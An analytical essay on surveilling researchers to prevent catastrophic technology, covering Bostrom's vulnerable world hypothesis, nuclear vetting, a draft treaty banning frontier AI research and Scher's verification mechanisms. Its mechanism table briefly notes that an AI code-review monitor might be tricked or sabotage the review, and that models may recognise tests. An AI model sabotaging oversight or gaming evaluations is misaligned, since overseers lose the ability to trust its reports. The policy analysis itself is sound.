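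His main example is an imaginary history of the atomic bomb in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass, without uranium or plutonium. The physicist who discovered this couldn't persuade colleagues to keep quiet without telling them why. If the government closed every physics department, the expelled students would try to guess the reason, and some would guess right. No one could collect all the world's glass either.

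The vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain abilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the *semi-anarchic default condition*. Devastation here means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features:

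- *Limited preventive policing.* States can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing something that nearly everyone opposes.
- *Limited global governance.* Countries have no reliable way to solve problems together when their vital security interests are at stake.
- *Diverse motives.* Many people and states act out of self-interest, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls this last group the *apocalyptic residual*.

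Bostrom doesn't claim that the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it is false.

The historical evidence that individuals are becoming more dangerous is mixed. The economist Robin Hanson's blog post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that one person working alone can't kill more people today than 2,000 years ago. It also quotes Anders Sandberg, who found that the deadliness of weapons rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb. But on his measure, a Kalashnikov rifle and a nuclear weapon are about equally deadly per dollar, and the heavier weapons need large support teams. A black ball would have to break this pattern, which is possible but hasn't happened yet.

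Watching individuals helps with only some of the dangers Bostrom describes. If a new weapon gives an advantage to whichever country strikes first, the danger comes from the governments running the surveillance. If the harm comes from millions of people each doing a little damage, as with carbon emissions, officials can punish polluters afterwards, and missing a few does little harm. Surveillance matters most when one person, or a handful, could do irreparable damage.

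### A camera around every neck

Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones that point in every direction. Software analyzes the recordings as they arrive and sends anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer through the tag or send a drone or the police. The software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until an investigation needs them. Other people and AI systems monitor the officers.

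Bostrom calculates that monitoring everyone on Earth would take less than 1% of world output if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, or roughly $1.1 trillion a year for 8 billion people. The $140 figure is not a forecast, but cameras and computing have been getting cheaper for decades, so cost may not be the main obstacle for long. He adds that the system might save money by preventing ordinary crime.

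A system that stops only some attackers would reduce the risk by much less than the share of attackers it stops. Nobody knows how destructive a black ball would be, so devastating civilisation might take one attacker, a thousand or a million. Bostrom treats each factor of ten in that number as about equally likely. Halving the number of attackers removes about 0.3 of a factor of ten (log₁₀ 2). If the plausible range covers three to six factors of ten, the risk falls by 5% to 10%, which is also Bostrom's estimate. He was discussing attempts to change people's motives, but the same arithmetic applies to arresting them. Stopping 90% of attackers would remove one factor of ten and lower the risk by 17% to 33%.

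Bostrom also argues that waiting for a clear threat may be too late. A laboratory could publish a paper, and the next week a blogger could explain how anyone can use it to kill millions. Governments might have days to respond, while the surveillance system would take years to build. They could build it in advance and leave it mostly switched off, but he admits that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", with the risk that someone would switch it on fully.

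He also concedes that such a system could protect a dictator from rebellion or let an intolerant majority hunt down people with unpopular beliefs, and that people who know everything they say is recorded may stop saying anything interesting. He deliberately does not say whether the benefits outweigh these dangers. As a safeguard, he suggests structured transparency, in which several independent bodies would have to agree before the system operates.

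Much narrower measures could come first. Bostrom mentions background checks and monitoring for staff in certain biology laboratories, and having a few closely watched companies make DNA to order so that nobody needs their own synthesis machine. These measures work best while a dangerous technique is new and still takes special skill and equipment. Once ordinary people can use it, watching the experts no longer protects anyone, so people need to find another defence before then.

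### Vetted staff and unemployed weapons scientists

The United States has monitored people with nuclear responsibilities since the Manhattan Project. A security clearance starts with an investigation of a person's past. Since the 1960s, the military has also run a reliability programme for people who work with nuclear weapons, in which supervisors and medical staff keep checking whether each person is fit for the job. In the 1970s and 1980s, the programme removed thousands of people a year for reasons such as drug use, drinking and poor performance.

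Nobody is known to have stolen an American nuclear weapon, but vetting isn't the only reason. The weapons also have guards and locks, and the rules forbid anyone from being alone with one. Vetting has been less effective at keeping knowledge secret. Klaus Fuchs passed the security checks for the Manhattan Project and gave the design of the bomb to the Soviet Union. In 2014, the Air Force suspended about 90 missile officers at one Montana base over cheating on proficiency tests, although their jobs required a reliability certificate.

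The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an Army biodefence laboratory, posted the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. He died before any trial, and a later scientific review found that the laboratory evidence couldn't prove the case by itself. If the FBI was right, the attacker was one of the vetted experts whom narrow monitoring is supposed to cover.

A programme for former Soviet weapons scientists relied more on jobs than on monitoring. After the Soviet Union collapsed, thousands of these scientists were poorly paid or unpaid, and Western governments feared that Iran or North Korea would hire them. The International Science and Technology Center, which opened in Moscow in 1994, paid them to do civilian research alongside foreign colleagues. It eventually supported tens of thousands of people.

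The best evidence that the programme worked is a survey of 602 Russian scientists by Deborah Yarsike Ball and Theodore Gerber, published in 2005. About 20% said they would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq, and those with Western grants were less likely to say so. But the scientists who won grants may have differed from the rest in other ways, and those who said they would consider such work might not have taken it. Targeting was also a problem. In 2007, American government auditors sampled projects in a similar programme and found that more than half of the scientists paid through them had never claimed any weapons experience.

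Even so, the approach had advantages over surveillance. Scientists who wanted the salary had a reason to stay in contact, and those chosen by mistake received a grant rather than being interrogated. But the approach depended on political goodwill, and Russia withdrew in 2015.

### A treaty that restricts research

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose monitoring AI researchers as part of a draft treaty. They believe that superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task, could cause human extinction if it is built soon. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the size of AI training runs, tracks advanced chips, and bans some research.

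The research ban is there because limits on chips become less effective as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues put the improvement at about threefold a year, close to Aschenbrenner's estimate. The treaty would require inspection of any cluster larger than 16 H100 chips. If the trend continued for three years, a job that now needs 16 of those chips would need about 0.6 of one (16 ÷ 27). Inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

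Article VIII covers research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training spread across unmonitored sites, and on designing or making better AI chips. It leaves out research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or robots for specific tasks. An international body would divide the restricted research into supervised work, which governments monitor and make available for review, and banned work, which nobody may fund, teach, publish or host.

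Article IX then deals with the people:

- Each country sets up an agency that knows the researchers working close to the restricted areas and explains the rules to them.
- The agency imposes penalties severe enough to deter violations.
- It runs a secure channel where people can report a restricted discovery they made by accident.
- The United States and China interview researchers, whose home country may sit in to prevent misconduct.
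- Inspectors keep track of where relevant researchers work, and some of them are based inside organisations that used to do restricted research.

A slightly different version, *Article IX* on the website of the related book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would also have inspectors monitor researchers' whereabouts. That is much more intrusive than knowing who employs them.

The channel for accidental discoveries is a good idea, because a researcher testing a medical model could easily find a better way to train any model. But Article IX doesn't specify whether someone who reports promptly is safe from punishment. Without that protection, a frightened researcher would be sensible to delete the results and tell nobody, so the agency would never learn that others could make the same discovery.

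Article X protects whistleblowers. It forbids retaliation, cancels any secrecy agreement that would stop them from reporting a violation, and offers asylum to them and their families. It also allows inspections of suspicious sites at 24 hours' notice if an executive council agrees by consensus. The council's first members are the United States and China, so either country could apparently block an inspection of itself.

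### Twenty-eight ways to check

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how governments could tell whether anyone is breaking such a ban. It lists 28 mechanisms, a few of which prevent violations instead of detecting them.

Eight are meant to detect secret projects. He puts *whistleblowers* first. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects, and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. *Intelligence agencies* can watch known experts for signs such as chip rentals or unusual hiring. They can also look for unknown projects, though AI research leaves fewer physical traces than a weapons factory. *Interviews* have a precedent in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets inspectors question staff.

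An international judge accepted by the host country could issue search warrants. The chemical weapons treaty allows short-notice inspections that no member may refuse, but no country has ever demanded one, which suggests that a right to inspect can be politically hard to use. Investigators could also run sting operations, offering researchers illegal work to see who accepts. Leaders could publicly order everyone to report violations, as the director of the CIA did in 1973 for activities outside the agency's charter.

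The last of the eight is the *polygraph*, which the CIA and NSA require for their staff. Scher notes that scientists haven't established that it works for screening, but he thinks even a weak signal could be useful to prompt further investigation.

For organisations that openly do related work, he lists twelve more:

| Mechanism | How it would work | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| AI code review | An AI system reads code and experiment logs and reports only possible violations | Users may trick the system, or it may sabotage the review |
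| Resident auditors | Inspectors work in the organisation full time, as they do at American nuclear plants | More intrusive than asking for records |
| Monitoring software | Work devices record what staff do | Oversight by outside inspectors would be new |
| Secure workplaces | Staff work without personal devices | Restricts people who have done nothing wrong |
| Signed statements | Five or more employees from different divisions declare that no banned work is under way | Useless against a skilled and determined violator |
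| Registration of plans | Researchers describe supervised projects before starting | Nobody can reliably predict where research will lead |
| Review before publication | Officials check results first | Much computing research happens in public |
| Records on request | The organisation keeps logs for inspectors | Weaker evidence than an auditor on site |
| Tests of new models | An unexplained jump in ability suggests hidden research | Models may recognise tests, and secret models escape them |
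| Education | Officials explain the rules and how to report violations | Doesn't show whether anyone obeys |
| Checks on chip-design software | Its makers serve only approved projects | Matters only if the ban covers chips |
| Checks on chip factories | Inspectors compare new chips with older ones | Matters only if the ban covers chips |

Another five mechanisms monitor the chips. Inspectors could review training runs for unfamiliar methods, scan what people ask AI models to do, check training data, look for signs of experiments in a chip's power use, or allow chips to run only approved models. Reviewing training runs seems the most useful, because someone who invents a better method in secret still wants a large cluster to exploit it, and inspectors are most likely to know about the large clusters.

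The remaining three would keep AI systems that can do AI research from being built, keep existing ones from spreading, and secure the methods and data that companies already have. Scher suggests doing the first by limiting code to 5% of a model's training data. The second rules out publishing the weights of any model that can do AI research, so this kind of monitoring would also require restricting publication.

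Scher thinks that whistleblowers and intelligence work are the most promising ways to find secret projects, and that automated checks are the best way to monitor known organisations. He is unsure whether countries could verify a ban at all.

### Are there few enough people to watch?

Any measure that targets researchers depends on there being few of them. Scher and colleagues added up the people credited on six well-known models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, and got 2,708. Allowing for companies that don't publish such lists, they estimated the research staff of the top AI companies at about 5,000. David Luan, who led an Amazon research laboratory, guessed in 2025 that there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with the computing budget for a leading model.

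About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, roughly a million work for the main chip companies, and millions or tens of millions have basic technical knowledge of AI. Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable estimate of the number of relevant people.

These figures describe who does the work now, but others might be able to do it. Luan's 150 are people he would trust with a huge budget, and a clever idea may not need one. Scher cites a study of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that around half of them took less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. The treaty would let anyone keep more than twice that much without inspection. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so an outsider with eight chips would often not know which ideas were good.

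A ban would also shrink the group. Most researchers want a legal job and a salary, and Scher guesses that total effort would fall to 1% to 10% of its earlier level, though he calls this speculative. Those who carried on would be the most committed, or would be working for a government that protects them.

The premise gets much weaker as AI systems take over the research. A secret project now needs both rare experts and chips. If a model can do the experts' work, the project needs only the model and the chips, and anyone can copy a model. Methods for monitoring people, such as interviewing former colleagues and tracking job changes, don't work on a model file. Scher expects AI to do a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time any such agreement takes effect.

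Automating the research removes one objection to monitoring, since few people mind if inspectors read everything an AI system writes. But inspectors can do this only for systems running on chips they know about. Monitoring researchers is therefore most useful early on, as Bostrom said of screening biologists. A treaty signed after AI can do the research would have to rely on finding hidden chips.

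### Nine violators and a hundred innocent people

Even in a small group, false alarms can far outnumber real cases, as they would if AI systems reported each other. If 10 of 10,000 researchers are breaking the rules, a check that catches 90% of violators and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag 9 violators and about 100 innocent researchers.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Violators | 9 | 1 |
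| Other researchers | About 100 | About 9,890 |

Only about 8% of the people flagged have done anything wrong. If the agency repeats the check every year and the errors are independent, nearly 10% of innocent researchers will come under suspicion at least once in a decade (1 − 0.99¹⁰). If the population were 10 million, still with 10 violators, a single check would produce about 100,000 false alarms.

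Real tests can be much worse. When the US National Research Council reviewed polygraphs in 2003, it also imagined 10 spies among 10,000 employees. A test set to catch eight of the spies would fail about 1,600 innocent people. Setting it to fail only about 40 innocent people would let eight of the ten spies pass.

A second check of the same quality, using different evidence, would narrow the 109 flagged researchers to about eight violators and one innocent person. But if both checks flag people for the same reason, such as frequent calls to relatives in China, the second will mostly repeat the first's mistakes. Whistleblowing has an advantage over screening because a tip usually starts from something a person saw, whereas screening covers everyone.

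The harm from a false alarm depends on what follows it. A short conversation about an unusual chip order is a nuisance, but an arrest can end a career. Bostrom expects that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Before any disaster, hardly anyone would accept that ratio, and people would be right to ask how the monitoring agency knows the ratio isn't higher.

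### What suspicion did to American science

The United States has investigated scientists as a group fairly recently. In 2018 the Justice Department began the China Initiative, a campaign against the theft of American technology for China. It produced some convictions for stealing trade secrets, but many of the cases against academics accused them of failing to disclose Chinese funding or jobs. *MIT Technology Review* examined the cases in 2021 and found that nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage and that only about a quarter had been convicted by then.

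One of them was Gang Chen, an engineering professor at MIT. Federal agents arrested him in January 2021, and prosecutors dropped the charges a year later. The department ended the programme in February 2022. It denied that prosecutors had acted out of prejudice but accepted that the programme had created a harmful impression of bias.

The sociologist Yu Xie and his colleagues surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities around that time. Some 42% said they were afraid to conduct research, and 61% had thought about leaving the country. People with strong feelings may have been more likely to answer, so the true shares could be lower. But the survey suggests that the fear reached far beyond the few people prosecutors charged.

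An older case shows how a country can lose an expert to a rival by treating him as a security risk. In 1950 the American government took away the security clearance of Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist at Caltech, because it suspected him of communism. It kept him under partial house arrest for five years, then let him go to China, where he led the development of the country's missiles.

Monitoring AI researchers might not have the same result. A rule based on a person's work would be fairer than suspicion based on where their parents were born. But many leading AI researchers in the United States come from China, and an agency looking for secret links with Chinese projects would be under pressure to start with them.

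### Permission to leave China

China already restricts foreign travel by some AI experts. In March 2025, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*, the government advised AI executives not to visit the United States because it was concerned about leaks and staff poaching. Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, reported that by May 2026 some people at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval for any trip abroad (published in The Straits Times as *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*).

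China had long applied such limits to nuclear scientists and the heads of state companies. Extending them to private firms was unusual. Officials chose people by their importance to the country as well as by rank or employer. Nobody outside the government seems to know how many people are on the list. While investigating the sale to Meta of Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore, the authorities also barred two of its founders from leaving China.

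The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026) reports that China extended the limits later in the year to the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives, who now need approval even for short trips. The sources are again unnamed.

Published rules that came into force on 15 September 2026 allow the Chinese government to stop people from leaving the country if it decides they endanger "industrial or technological security". In The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), the political scientist Chong Ja Ian warns that officials can define such terms vaguely and adjust them easily.

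The reports give no figures on whether the limits are causing talented people to leave. Bloomberg expects them to make recruitment harder and to push ambitious engineers to go abroad earlier, before they are important enough to need permission. That is plausible, and it would mean that a policy meant to retain senior engineers drives away younger ones.

The Chinese limits protect a national advantage and have little to do with public safety, so they are a poor test of the treaty. But they conflict with it in practice. The treaty relies on foreign officials interviewing researchers and on asylum for whistleblowers and their families. A Chinese engineer who needs permission to travel, and whose children need it too, can't easily accept asylum.

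### Inspecting the monitors

People whose job is to monitor others sometimes abuse it. In 2013 the NSA's inspector general disclosed twelve cases over ten years in which staff had deliberately misused the agency's surveillance systems, several of them to spy on spouses or lovers. Twelve is a small number for such a large agency, but it includes only the cases that were detected.

Officials can also use security rules against experts who disagree with them. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that built the atomic bomb, lost his clearance in 1954 after opposing a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. The government cancelled that decision in 2022, 55 years after his death, because the process had been unfair and had broken the government's own rules. AI researchers would need to be able to say that a ban is too strict or too weak without the monitoring agency treating their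 criticism as a warning sign.

Scher acknowledges that governments could misuse his mechanisms for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Some of his designs reduce this danger. The software that reviews code would show inspectors only signs of a violation, and an outside judge would have to approve searches.

The draft treaty also has some protections. Researchers can ask the international body whether their work is restricted, a witness from the home country can attend interviews, and reports have to keep private details confidential as far as possible. American and Chinese inspectors would also monitor each other's researchers, so neither government could easily use its own agency to hide a project. This is a limited version of the reciprocal monitoring Brin wants, because the two governments would monitor each other but their scientists would not monitor them.

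Article IX leaves each country to write the laws and set the penalties. If the agency wrongly accuses a researcher in a country with independent courts, the researcher can appeal to them. In a country without independent courts, the article gives the government another reason to question people it already dislikes.

Scher and colleagues accept that their plan could help authoritarian governments, but argue that the alternative is worse. Like Kokotajlo, they fear that a tiny group, perhaps one to ten people, would control a superintelligence. This is a strong reply for anyone who thinks superintelligence is likely to arrive soon. Someone who doubts that could object that the treaty would create a new system for monitoring scientists to prevent something that might never have happened.

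Secrecy rules would largely determine whether outsiders could check the monitors. An agency could publish how many people it flagged, how many it later cleared and how long that took, without revealing any dangerous research. Those numbers would show if it was mostly flagging innocent people. But for sensitive information, Scher and colleagues suggest adopting intelligence agencies' rule that nobody may pass on shared material without permission from the agency that supplied it. They note that this rule can keep information even from oversight bodies. The treaty could make an exception for courts and parliamentary committees, but then the United States and China would each have to trust the other's judges and politicians with its secrets.
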